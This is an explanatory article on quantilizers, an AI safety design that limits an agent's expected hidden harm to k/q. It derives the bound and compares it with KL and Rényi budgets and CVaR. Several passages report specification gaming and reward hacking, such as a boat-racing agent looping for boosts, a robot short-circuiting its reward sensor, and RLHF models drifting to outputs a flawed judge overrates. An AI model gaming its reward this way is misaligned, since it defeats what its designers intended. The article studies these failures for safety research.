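# Quantilizers, their bound on expected harm, and how much of it they use

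## What a quantilizer is and what a harm allowance is

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that picks its plans partly by chance. An ordinary maximizer takes the plan with the highest score, whereas a quantilizer keeps the top-scoring fraction q of plans and draws one of them at random. The fraction is a share of probability under a distribution that the designers already trust, such as how often people would choose each plan. The design guarantees that any harm the score leaves out is, on average, at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew its plans from the whole trusted distribution, so with q = 0.1 it is at most ten times as much.

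Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in a forum post, which LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* dates to 28 September 2015. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Her paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", followed at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix on 13 February 2016, according to the *AAAI Workshop* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography. The wiki entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair, although there have been small experiments since.

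### Why maximizing an incomplete score is a worry

The abstract of Taylor's paper, reproduced in MIRI's November 2015 announcement *New paper*, gives the example of an agent with the task of winning money on the stock market. The agent's score counts only the money it wins, not whether the market crashes. If a plan that sets off a crash earns one dollar more than the next-best plan, a maximizer takes it, even if it doesn't want a crash. A weak agent would probably never find such a plan, but a more capable one searches more widely and considers plans that no human trader would think of.

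Milder versions of this have already occurred in simulations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. In one, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew very long legs and fell over.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a more general argument for expecting trouble, taken from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose several features of the world matter, the score counts only some of them, and raising any feature takes resources. Then the state with the highest score has every uncounted feature at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted feature, and get a higher score.

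Neth gives a numerical example. A state with happiness x and beauty y has true value x + y, and resources limit the agent to states where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither x nor y is below zero. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This is a clear loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. So maximizing an incomplete score does not always make things worse than they were, and Neth notes that the theorem concerns the long run. How bad the outcome is depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected features can fall.

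Taylor put the problem in statistical terms in a follow-up post, *Another view of quantilizers*. A score can track what people want well across ordinary plans and still go badly wrong at its extremes. For example, a paperclip factory's output usually tracks how useful the factory is to its owner, but an astronomically high output is probably bad for the owner. Suppose the score overestimates a plan's true value by no more than one dollar on average, over the plans people would ordinarily choose. A plan that people would choose one time in a million could then be overestimated by a million dollars without breaking that condition (these figures are an illustration, not Taylor's). A maximizer has no reason to avoid such a plan, and the overestimate helps the plan rank high. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy calls this "Extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation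 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target.

### The definitions

A plan is one of the options an agent chooses between. It may be a single action or a whole course of conduct, and papers also use the terms "action" and "policy". Each plan has four quantities associated with it.

- The proxy score U is the stated utility by which the agent ranks plans. Where outcomes are uncertain it is an expected value. In the trading example it is the expected winnings.
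- The base distribution γ gives each plan a probability. The usual suggestion is the probability that a human would choose the plan.
- The hidden harm c is a cost of the plan that the proxy score does not count, such as the damage from a crash. It is zero or more, never negative. Nobody has to be able to write it down.
- The base harm k is the average hidden harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution. In symbols, k = Σ γ(a)c(a), where the sum runs over all plans a.

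In Taylor's statistical version, the hidden harm of a plan is the amount by which the score overestimates its true value. Carey describes much the same set-up in different terms. The proxy score is an "explicit reward", the hidden harm is the negative of an "implicit reward", and the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. Carey's reason for trusting this distribution is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. For example, a trader whose written brief is only to make money still doesn't crash markets, so a record of what traders do reflects this unwritten constraint.

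All this depends on k being small. If people themselves cause a lot of hidden harm, a limit set at a multiple of that harm gives little protection.

A q-quantilizer, for some q above 0 and up to 1, works as follows. Rank all plans by proxy score from the top, and go down the list adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. The agent then draws one plan with these probabilities:

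- γ(a)/q for a plan that lies wholly above the cut;
- whatever probability remains, so that the total comes to 1, for the plan on which the cut falls;
- zero for every plan below it.

An invented example with four plans shows how to handle the plan at the cut. Their base probabilities, from the highest score to the lowest, are 5%, 10%, 35% and 50%, and q is 0.1. The agent chooses the first plan with probability 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The cut falls halfway through the second plan, which gets the other 50%. The agent never chooses the third or the fourth. The first plan is ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the second is five times as likely.

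When several plans tie at the cut, a quantilizer needs a rule for dividing the remaining probability among them. Carey allows any order among the tied plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability in proportion to the plans' base probabilities. Either way, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is the probability cap, and the guarantee on harm follows from it.

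### A case with 1,000 plans

In an example constructed from the definition rather than taken from a source, 1,000 plans are equally likely under the base distribution, and no two have the same score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws each of the 100 highest-scoring plans with probability 1/100, compared with 1/1,000 under the base distribution, and never draws the other 900. The table gives the same calculation for other values of q.

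| q | Plans it can draw | Chance of each | Multiple of the base chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1/500 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1/10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

At q = 1 the agent draws from the whole base distribution, regardless of score. If that distribution describes people, the agent imitates them, including their mediocre plans. At q = 0.001 only the top plan is left, and the agent is a maximizer over this list. For values in between, MIRI describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score makes it favor plans that work well, while the base distribution limits it to plans that somebody might plausibly have chosen.

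Carey points out that as q shrinks toward zero, a quantilizer settles on the best plan that has some probability under the base distribution. An unrestricted maximizer can also take a plan that no human would choose, one with a base probability of zero. No quantilizer does that at any q, because its probability of choosing a plan is at most the plan's base probability divided by q, which in this case is zero.

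In practice nobody has a complete list of plans. An agent can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 sample plans from the base distribution, scoring them, and picking one of the best 100 at random. Smaller values of q require more samples. At q = 0.000001, the agent would need about a million samples to expect even one plan from the top millionth.

Quantilizing is close to an older idea, satisficing, which means accepting any plan that scores above some threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of it. But a plain satisficer has no rule for choosing among the plans that pass, and one way to pass almost any threshold is to build a maximizer and let it do the job. A quantilizer can also choose that plan if the base distribution gives it some probability, but the probability cap limits how often. If people would hand the task to a maximizer once in 100,000 times, a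 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 times. MIRI makes a similar point about an AI system with the goal of curing cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do this, however well it scores, if the plan is very improbable under the base distribution.

### Harm allowance and side-effect cap

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most k/q, the base harm divided by the quantile. This bound is the harm allowance. If the base harm is 1 unit, the allowance is 10 units at q = 0.1 and 100 units at q = 0.01. The bound follows from the probability cap in a few lines, and it holds for any hidden harm that is never negative.

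A harm allowance is different from a side-effect cap, though both could be called budgets. To set a side-effect cap, designers choose a side effect to measure and forbid every plan that exceeds a set amount. For the trading agent, the cap might be that no plan may make up more than 1% of a day's trading in any one stock. A plan at 1.01% would then be forbidden even though one at 0.99% would be allowed.

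The two behave differently even when the numbers match. Suppose that one of the 1,000 plans above does 1,000 units of harm and the other 999 do none. The base harm is then 1 unit and the allowance at q = 0.1 is 10 units. A quantilizer may still draw the harmful plan, if it is among the top 100, and then the harm is 1,000 units in one go. The allowance permits this because it limits the average over possible draws and not the outcome of any one of them. A side-effect cap of 10 units would remove that plan from the list altogether. On the other hand, a cap requires somebody to have thought of the harm beforehand and found a way to measure it, and the allowance requires neither. (Again the numbers are made up for illustration.)

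A side-effect cap restricts which plans the agent may consider, and a maximizer will often choose a plan right at the cap. Neth's example is similar, though the limit is on resources rather than side effects. The happiness-maximizer uses all the resources because any left over would have produced more happiness. Boundary-seeking here means systematically choosing plans at or near a limit because the last permitted unit still raises the score. The harm allowance, by contrast, is not part of the quantilizer's procedure. The agent ranks plans by U and draws according to γ, without needing to know c or k.

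The harm allowance limits a quantilizer's expected harm but doesn't determine how much it actually causes. The share spent measures this as the quantilizer's actual expected harm divided by its harm allowance. A share of 1 means that the quantilizer causes all the expected harm the guarantee permits, and a share near 0 means that the guarantee is very loose. A quantilizer might push toward its limit much as a maximizer does, reach it by chance, or leave most of the allowance unused. The share spent depends on how much of the base distribution's expected harm comes from its highest-scoring plans.

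## The expected-cost bound and what it caps

Write Q(a) for the probability that a q-quantilizer chooses plan a. The bound on its expected harm then takes three steps.

1. For every plan, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. This is the probability cap.
2. Multiplying both sides by the plan's hidden harm gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q. This step needs the harm to be zero or more, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.
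3. Adding up over all plans gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = k/q. The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden harm, and the right side is the harm allowance.

The cap follows from the definition for every plan except the one at the cut, which Carey covers with a short lemma. Suppose the plans above the cut have a total base probability of G. The quantilizer assigns them a total probability of G/q, which leaves (q − G)/q for the plan at the cut. Adding that plan's base probability to G gives at least q, so its base probability is at least q − G. The quantilizer therefore assigns it at most its base probability divided by q.

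The three steps don't depend on how good the proxy score is, so the bound would hold even if somebody had designed the score to rank the most harmful plans highest. The bound does assume that a plan does the same harm whoever picks it. If other traders copy a strategy because a machine chose it, the harm the strategy does when a human chooses it may be the wrong figure to multiply.

If a plan's true value is its score minus its hidden harm, the bound also implies that the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q.

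### Harms that either happen or don't

For a harm such as a market crash, the designers may care only about whether it happens. Let c(a) be the probability that plan a causes the event. The base harm k is then p, the probability of the event when the agent draws from the base distribution, and the bound becomes a limit on the event's probability under the quantilizer:

probability of the event ≤ min(1, p/q).

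The table gives this limit for a few cases, calculated from the formula.

| Probability under the base distribution | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 10 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | none |
| 10% | 20% | none | none |

Once p reaches q, the formula gives 1, which is no limit. If a tenth of people's actions lead to the event, those could be the highest-scoring tenth, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then cause the event every time. The guarantee is therefore strong only for events that people almost never cause. Lowering q removes the limit for more events. At q = 0.01, there is no limit for any accident that people cause at least one time in a hundred.

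The bound also limits the probability of large harms. A harm of h units or more has a probability of at most k/(qh), since otherwise those harms alone would push the average above k/q. With a base harm of 1 unit and q = 0.1, a harm of 1,000 units or more has a probability of at most 1%. The earlier example, in which one of 1,000 equally likely plans does 1,000 units of harm, reaches this limit exactly when the harmful plan is among the top 100.

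### Why the guarantee needs the probability cap

The derivation shows that the probability cap is enough to limit every hidden harm. Taylor also proved the converse, that an agent must obey the cap if its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base harm for every possible hidden harm.

The proof shows that if the agent breaks the cap on some plan a, some assignment of harms breaks the guarantee. In this assignment, plan a has a harm of 1/γ(a) and every other plan has a harm of zero, so the base harm is 1. The agent's expected harm is its probability of choosing the plan divided by γ(a), which is more than 1/q because the agent has broken the cap.

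For example, suppose an agent chooses a plan 20% of the time when people choose it 1% of the time. If the plan does 100 units of harm and all others do none, the base harm is 1 unit and the agent's expected harm is 20 units, twice the 10 units allowed at q = 0.1. The plan might in fact be harmless, but designers who rely on that need to know where the harm lies, and the guarantee was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

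Taylor's optimality result shows that no agent under the cap can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The cap limits the probability of each plan a to γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next plan, and continues until the total reaches 1. Under any other distribution, some plan is below its cap while a plan that scores no higher has some probability. Shifting probability to the first plan would raise the expected score, or leave it unchanged if the two scores are equal.

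Carey restates this as a comparison between guarantees. Suppose a strategy uses only plans with nonzero probability under the base distribution, and the largest multiple by which it raises any plan's probability is 1/q. In the worst case, all the hidden harm lies on the plan it raised most, and its expected harm is k/q. The q-quantilizer's expected harm is also at most k/q, and its expected score is at least as high, so no such strategy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer with the same multiple. This is a worst-case result, and an agent with some idea of which plans were harmful could do better in practice by avoiding them.

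A quantilizer therefore always gives every plan it can draw, except perhaps the one at the cut, as much probability as the cap permits. This looks a little like boundary-seeking, since leaving probability unused on a good plan would lower the expected score, but the cap limits how often the agent chooses a plan. The quantilizer uses its harm allowance in full only if all the base harm comes from plans whose probability is at the cap.

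The four-plan example from the definitions shows the difference. The base probabilities were 5%, 10%, 35% and 50%, and the 0.1-quantilizer chose each of the first two plans half the time. Suppose the plans do 2, 1, 4 and 0 units of harm.

| Plan | Hidden harm | Contribution to the harm allowance | Contribution to actual expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
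| Third | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 1.5 |

The quantilizer puts all its probability where the score is highest, but its expected harm is only 1.5 units, against a bound of 16. Most of the bound comes from the third plan, which people often choose and the quantilizer never does. If the 4 units of harm came from the first plan instead, and the other plans did none, the quantilizer's expected harm would equal the bound.

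### When the guarantee fails

The bound requires that hidden effects can make a plan worse than its score indicates, but not better. Carey examines what happens when hidden benefits are also possible. In the table, k is the average net harm (harm minus benefits) under the base distribution, and the guarantee applies to the true value.

| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true value |
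|---|---|---|
| Benefit of at most b, unlimited harm (Theorems 5 and 6) | A quantilizer | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − b(1/q − 1) |
| Harm of at most h, unlimited benefit (Theorems 7 and 8) | The maximizer or the base distribution, whichever does better | Top score − h, or base average score − k |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit (Theorems 9 and 10) | The base distribution | Base average score − k |

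When benefits have a known upper limit b, the proof uses each plan's shortfall from that best case. The original argument applies because the shortfall is never negative. The average shortfall is k + b under the base distribution, so it is at most (k + b)/q for the quantilizer. Subtracting b gives a limit on average net harm of k/q + b(1/q − 1).

The extra term can be large. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit is 10 units if hidden benefits are impossible, 28 units if they can reach 2, and 910 units if they can reach 100 (figures calculated from Carey's formula). The guarantee is therefore much weaker for designers who think the score misses big benefits as well as harms, even if people do little net harm.

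When benefits are unlimited but harm is not, a quantilizer between the two extremes is no longer the best choice. Suppose that the top score is 10, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 8, the base distribution averages 5, and no plan does more than 4 units of hidden harm. Let the base distribution's net harm be 0.1. In the worst case for the quantilizer, every plan it can draw does 4 units of harm. The remaining 90% of the base distribution could hide this by doing a third of a unit of good each, which brings the net harm under the base distribution down to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The quantilizer then guarantees only 8 − 4 = 4, while the maximizer guarantees 6 and the base distribution 4.9. (The numbers are invented, and without hidden benefits the quantilizer would guarantee 7.)

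Carey states in Theorem 8 that no strategy can guarantee more than either the maximizer's figure or the base distribution's, but the proof shows only that no strategy can guarantee more than the higher of the two. The weaker claim must be right, because by Theorem 7 each of the two strategies achieves its own figure.

If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial a plan can be, any departure from the base distribution can be disastrous, and only exact imitation avoids this risk. An agent that departs from the distribution must choose some plan more often than people do and another less often. If the first plan is enormously harmful, the second is enormously beneficial, and the two effects cancel under the base distribution, the agent gets too much of the harm and too little of the benefit. Its expected loss grows without limit as both effects get larger.

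The other condition is that the agent takes only plans in the base distribution's support, meaning plans to which it gives some probability. A plan that people would never choose adds nothing to the base harm, however destructive it is, so an agent that takes such a plan even occasionally has no limit on its expected harm. A quantilizer meets this condition automatically, provided it draws from the true base distribution and not from a model that gives some probability to plans people would never choose.

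### Taylor's worry about butterfly effects

One-sided harm is a reasonable assumption for a narrow task with few side effects, but much less so for actions with long chains of consequences. Taylor worried that such chains might make most ordinary actions either very good or very bad, with the good and bad roughly cancelling on average. MIRI lists base distributions of this kind among the situations that quantilizers handle poorly.

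In an invented example, people choose among 1,000 equally likely plans. The side effects do 1,000 units of good in half the plans and 1,000 units of harm in the other half, so people appear to do no harm on balance. Suppose that 80 of the 100 highest-scoring plans are harmful. A 0.1-quantilizer then has an expected loss of 800 units and an expected gain of 200, for a net loss of 600, whereas the expected loss and gain are both 500 when people choose.

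The bound doesn't help here with either way of counting. If the designers count only the harms, the base harm is 500 and the allowance is 5,000, but no plan can do more than 1,000 units of harm. The allowance falls below 1,000 only if q is above 0.5. If they count the net effect, k is zero and b is 1,000, and Carey's formula gives a limit of 9,000.

How serious this is depends on whether the score is related to the side effects. If it isn't, the top 100 plans should include about 50 of each kind, and the effects will still roughly cancel. The score seems likely to be unrelated to consequences nobody can foresee. But Taylor was concerned with a superintelligent agent, which might be able to predict which ordinary actions would turn out well and which badly. Its ranking could then reflect differences that look like noise to people. Taylor left open how much this would matter in practice.

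### Adding imitation to the score

A simpler alternative to a quantilizer is an agent rewarded both for its score and for choosing plans that people would choose. The agent takes the plan with the highest weighted sum of the two. Carey objects that this does not guarantee similar protection, because the agent can settle on a single plan, and a single plan can have unlimited hidden harm.

The list of 1,000 equally likely plans is an extreme case. All the plans are equally human-like, so the imitation term makes no difference, whatever its weight. The agent takes the top-scoring plan every time, 1,000 times as often as people do. If the base probabilities differ, the agent may prefer a more common plan, but it still takes that plan every time. If people choose that plan 1% of the time, harm is limited to 100 times the base harm.

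When plans vary continuously, as steering angles do, an agent that always picks one angle has no guarantee at all, because any exact angle has a base probability of zero. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee because it spreads its choice over a range of angles that people use with a total probability of at least q.

### Limiting the KL divergence instead

Another way to keep an agent close to the base distribution is to limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent that chooses plan a with probability P(a), this is

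KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/γ(a)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the agent's own choices, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each plan is under the agent's distribution than under the base distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the agent copies the base distribution and infinite if the agent might take a plan outside that distribution's support. Developers often use a KL penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The proxy score comes from a reward model learned from people's judgments, and the base distribution is the pre-trained language model that RLHF starts from. Unlike the weighted sum above, a KL penalty applies to the agent's whole distribution, so it discourages the agent from settling on a single plan.

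A limit on KL divergence constrains an average over plans, whereas a quantilizer's probability cap limits each plan separately. If the cut falls between two plans, each plan the quantilizer can draw is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The quantilizer's KL divergence is then log(1/q), which equals 1 nat when q ≈ 0.37. The table compares how far this quantilizer and an agent with a KL budget of 1 nat could raise the probability of a rare event, with figures calculated from the definitions.

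| Probability under the base distribution | Highest probability with a KL budget of 1 nat | Highest probability for a quantilizer with q ≈ 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 2.7 in a trillion |

For a one-in-a-million event, the KL budget permits a probability of 9.5%, about 35,000 times as high as the quantilizer's. For a one-in-a-trillion event, it still permits 4.3%. The agent can stay within the budget because the large log ratio counts only when the event happens, and the agent can leave everything else nearly unchanged. Holding the one-in-a-million event to 2.7 in a million would require a KL budget of about a millionth of a nat, which would leave the agent almost no room to improve its score.

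These are the most that a budget permits, and an agent reaches them only if the score rewards the event enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed how bad the outcome can be when the proxy score has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, an agent can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

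The proof uses a very high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c or more to the average score, since those scores are all above t. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

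The same theorem applies if hidden harm is the heavy-tailed quantity. As an illustration, suppose that under the base distribution the harm exceeds t units with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The base harm is then 1.5 units. An agent could raise the probability of a harm above a million units to 1 in 10,000 with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats, and its expected harm would be about 150 units. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a harm allowance of about 1.505 units. A KL budget therefore does not cap expected harm when harm is heavy-tailed, whereas the harm allowance is finite whenever the base harm is.

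Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when an agent's score becomes extremely high but the true value is no better than under the base distribution. They also proved that if the score's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value increase without limit. To see which case was more realistic, they tested two open reward models of the time, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text that would get extreme scores from Starling also found little to exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

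This is only partly reassuring about those two models, because light tails protect the true value only if the errors are independent of it, and Kwa and colleagues think that this assumption probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that heavy optimization against small reward models lowered the true value, which would not have happened if the errors had been light-tailed and independent.

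Part of the result also applies to quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base level, because the highest scores are then nearly all due to error. So a quantilizer with a very small q may gain nothing from its selection, even though the cap still limits any separate harm.

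Later work has looked for penalties that cope with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(P‖γ) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ γ(a)(P(a)/γ(a))^α.

As α falls toward 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios count for more, and at infinite order the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Limiting that to log(1/q) is the same as imposing a quantilizer's probability cap. The orders in between offer intermediate protection. A budget of 1 nat at order 2 lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected proxy score finite for a class of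 heavy-tailed scores where a KL budget can fail to do so. In their experiments, higher orders also reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the reward it stood for.

KL-regularized training can go wrong even without heavy tails. The policy that maximizes a score U under a KL penalty multiplies each output's base probability by e^(βU) and rescales the total to 1, where β measures how strongly training favors high scores. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with one good output and a set of bad ones that the base model rarely produces. All the scores are bounded, and an automated judge scores the bad outputs slightly higher than the good one.

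Suppose the bad outputs have a total base probability of one in a million, and the judge scores them 1 point above the good output when they deserve 1 point below it. On typical outputs the judge looks excellent, with a mean squared error of 4 in a million. But at β ≈ 13.8 the trained model produces bad outputs half the time, and at β = 20 it produces them 99.8% of the time. The first of these models has a divergence of about 6.2 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q ≈ 0.002, and it also takes the bad outputs first because they have the highest scores. It produces them only about 0.05% of the time. (The probabilities and divergences here are calculated from the paper's formulas.)

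Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the judge before training, using expert checks on a sample that includes outputs training might amplify. Their bound on the resulting loss is the judge's remaining error multiplied by the largest possible ratio of an output's probability after training to its frequency in the experts' sample. The harm allowance rests on similar reasoning, with 1/q as the largest ratio. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, correcting the judge reduced the problem when experts checked the specially chosen outputs, but not when they checked ordinary ones.

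## How much of the harm allowance a quantilizer spends

The harm allowance is k/q wherever the hidden harm lies, but a quantilizer's actual harm depends on which plans do the harm. A quantilizer chooses plans above the cut 1/q times as often as people do and never chooses those below it. Its expected harm is therefore 1/q times the sum of γ(a)c(a) over the top q of the base distribution. The allowance is 1/q times the same sum over all plans, so the factor 1/q cancels when we divide one by the other:

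share spent = (Σ γ(a)c(a) over the top q) ÷ (Σ γ(a)c(a) over all plans).

In other words, the share spent is the fraction of the base distribution's total harm that comes from its top-q plans. If the cut falls partway through a plan, only the part of its base probability above the cut counts. (The formula and the worked figures below are calculations from the definitions, not published results.)

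In the earlier four-plan example, the base harm was 1.6 units. The top 10% included all of the first plan and half of the second, which contributed 0.1 and 0.05 units of that harm. The quantilizer therefore spent 0.15/1.6, or about 9%, of its allowance, which matches its expected harm of 1.5 units out of an allowed 16.

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the share of the allowance a quantilizer uses is the fraction of human-caused cases that come from the top actions it samples from. Suppose 30% of the crashes human traders cause come from trades in the top tenth by expected winnings. A 0.1-quantilizer then uses 30% of its allowance and causes crashes three times as often as people do. Designers with a good record of past accidents could estimate the share without knowing why the accidents happened, but they couldn't estimate it for a harm that nobody has noticed.

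The share of the harm allowance used is 1 if all the harm comes from the top-q plans and 0 if those plans are harmless. If harm is unrelated to score, the top-q plans account for a fraction q of the harm, so the share is q and the quantilizer does as much harm as people do. It does more harm than people only if the share is above q.

### Three cases with the same base harm

Suppose ten of the 1,000 equally likely plans do 100 units of harm each and the others do none. The base harm is 1 unit, and the allowance at q = 0.1 is 10 units. The table shows how the quantilizer's expected harm depends on where the harmful plans rank.

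| Position of the ten harmful plans | Quantilizer's expected harm | Share spent | Maximizer's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The ten best scores | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Somewhere in the lower half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the trading example, harm unrelated to score might come from a clerical error, which can happen with any trade. Harm at the top of the score ranking might come from manipulating the market, which is harmful and profitable for the same reason. Harm in the lower half might come from a clumsy order that disrupts the market and loses money.

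The figures in the first row are averages over random arrangements. In about a third of these arrangements, none of the ten harmful plans is in the top 100, so the share is zero. In about a quarter, two or more of them are in the top 100, so the share is at least 0.2.

In all three cases, the quantilizer is equally likely to choose any of the top 100 plans. It uses its whole allowance in the second case only because the harmful plans happen to have the highest scores. This isn't boundary-seeking, because using more of the allowance doesn't raise the score.

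A quantilizer can also have higher expected harm than a maximizer. If the ten harmful plans rank 91st to 100th, the quantilizer's expected harm is still 10 units, but the maximizer takes the top plan and does no harm.

### When randomizing helps

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizing agent looks for many states with a high observed reward, picks one at random and stays there. If there are far more good states than faulty ones, it will probably pick a good one. The paper also derives a bound on how much true reward the agent loses.

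They point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the environment had placed the faulty states at random. The first row of the table shows this case, where the quantilizer and the maximizer both have a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The quantilizer gives up some of the score without reducing the harm.

Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Quicksort is fast on a list in random order but very slow on some other orders. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 steps in the fast case and a million in the slow one. Shuffling the list first protects against a bad order, but is pointless if the list is already random.

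Faults in a reward signal are probably not spread randomly through an agent's ranking of states by reward. A sensor may fail in an arbitrary state, but if the fault gives a maximum reading, it moves that state to the top of the ranking, and the agent prefers it. Everitt and colleagues note that in their examples the faulty states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if the faults were randomly distributed. If a fault lowers the reading instead, the agent will tend to avoid that state.

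### Average harm and the harm of a single draw

In the second case, the quantilizer has a 90% chance of doing no harm and a 10% chance of doing 100 units, so its expected harm is 10 units. The harm allowance limits only this average. The table shows three ways to distribute the same total harm among the best-scoring plans. In all three, the base harm is 1 unit and the share is 1 at q = 0.1.

| Harmful plans | Chance that a draw is harmful | Harm if it is | Expected harm |
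|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, 10 units each | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Top 10, 100 units each | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Top plan alone, 1,000 units | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

A company that could absorb a loss of 10 units but would go bankrupt at 100 should prefer a certain loss of 10 to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, even though the expected loss is the same. If bankruptcy is the main concern, it makes more sense to treat its probability as the hidden harm, as with the market crash earlier.

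*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an advantage of limiting only average harm. Designers can treat a class of plans as acceptably safe without trusting any particular plan in it, but they must be willing to accept whichever plan the agent draws.

### A tighter ceiling when the harm is known

The allowance covers every hidden harm with the same base harm, so it is often looser than necessary for one particular harm. Taylor's optimality result implies that, among agents that obey the probability cap, a quantilizer that ranks plans by that harm instead of by score has the highest expected harm. Its expected harm is the average harm of the worst fraction q of the base distribution.

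People in finance and insurance call this average conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and use it to describe how bad the worst losses are. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an equivalent definition, the expected loss under the worst distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was originally. With α = q, that limit is the probability cap. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) gives the version for a finite list of outcomes, where the weights add up to 1 and no weight exceeds its outcome's original probability divided by α.

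When the ten best-scoring plans do 100 units of harm each, the two ceilings compare as follows.

| q | Harm allowance k/q | Average harm of the worst q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 |

At q = 0.005, the quantilizer draws from the top five plans and does 100 units of harm every time. The allowance is 200 units, although no plan can do that much harm. The CVaR ceiling is 100 units because it accounts for how harmful the plans are.

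A formula in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) shows how the two ceilings are related. In the notation used here, it is

CVaR = v + (1/q) Σ γ(a) max(c(a) − v, 0),

where v is the harm at the edge of the worst q of plans. The second term covers only the harm in excess of v. For any other v, the right-hand side is still a valid ceiling, though it may be higher. A plan's harm is at most v plus its excess over v, and the excess is never negative, so the usual argument limits its average to 1/q times the base average. Setting v to zero gives k/q. The harm allowance is thus the ceiling we get without using any information about how harm is distributed.

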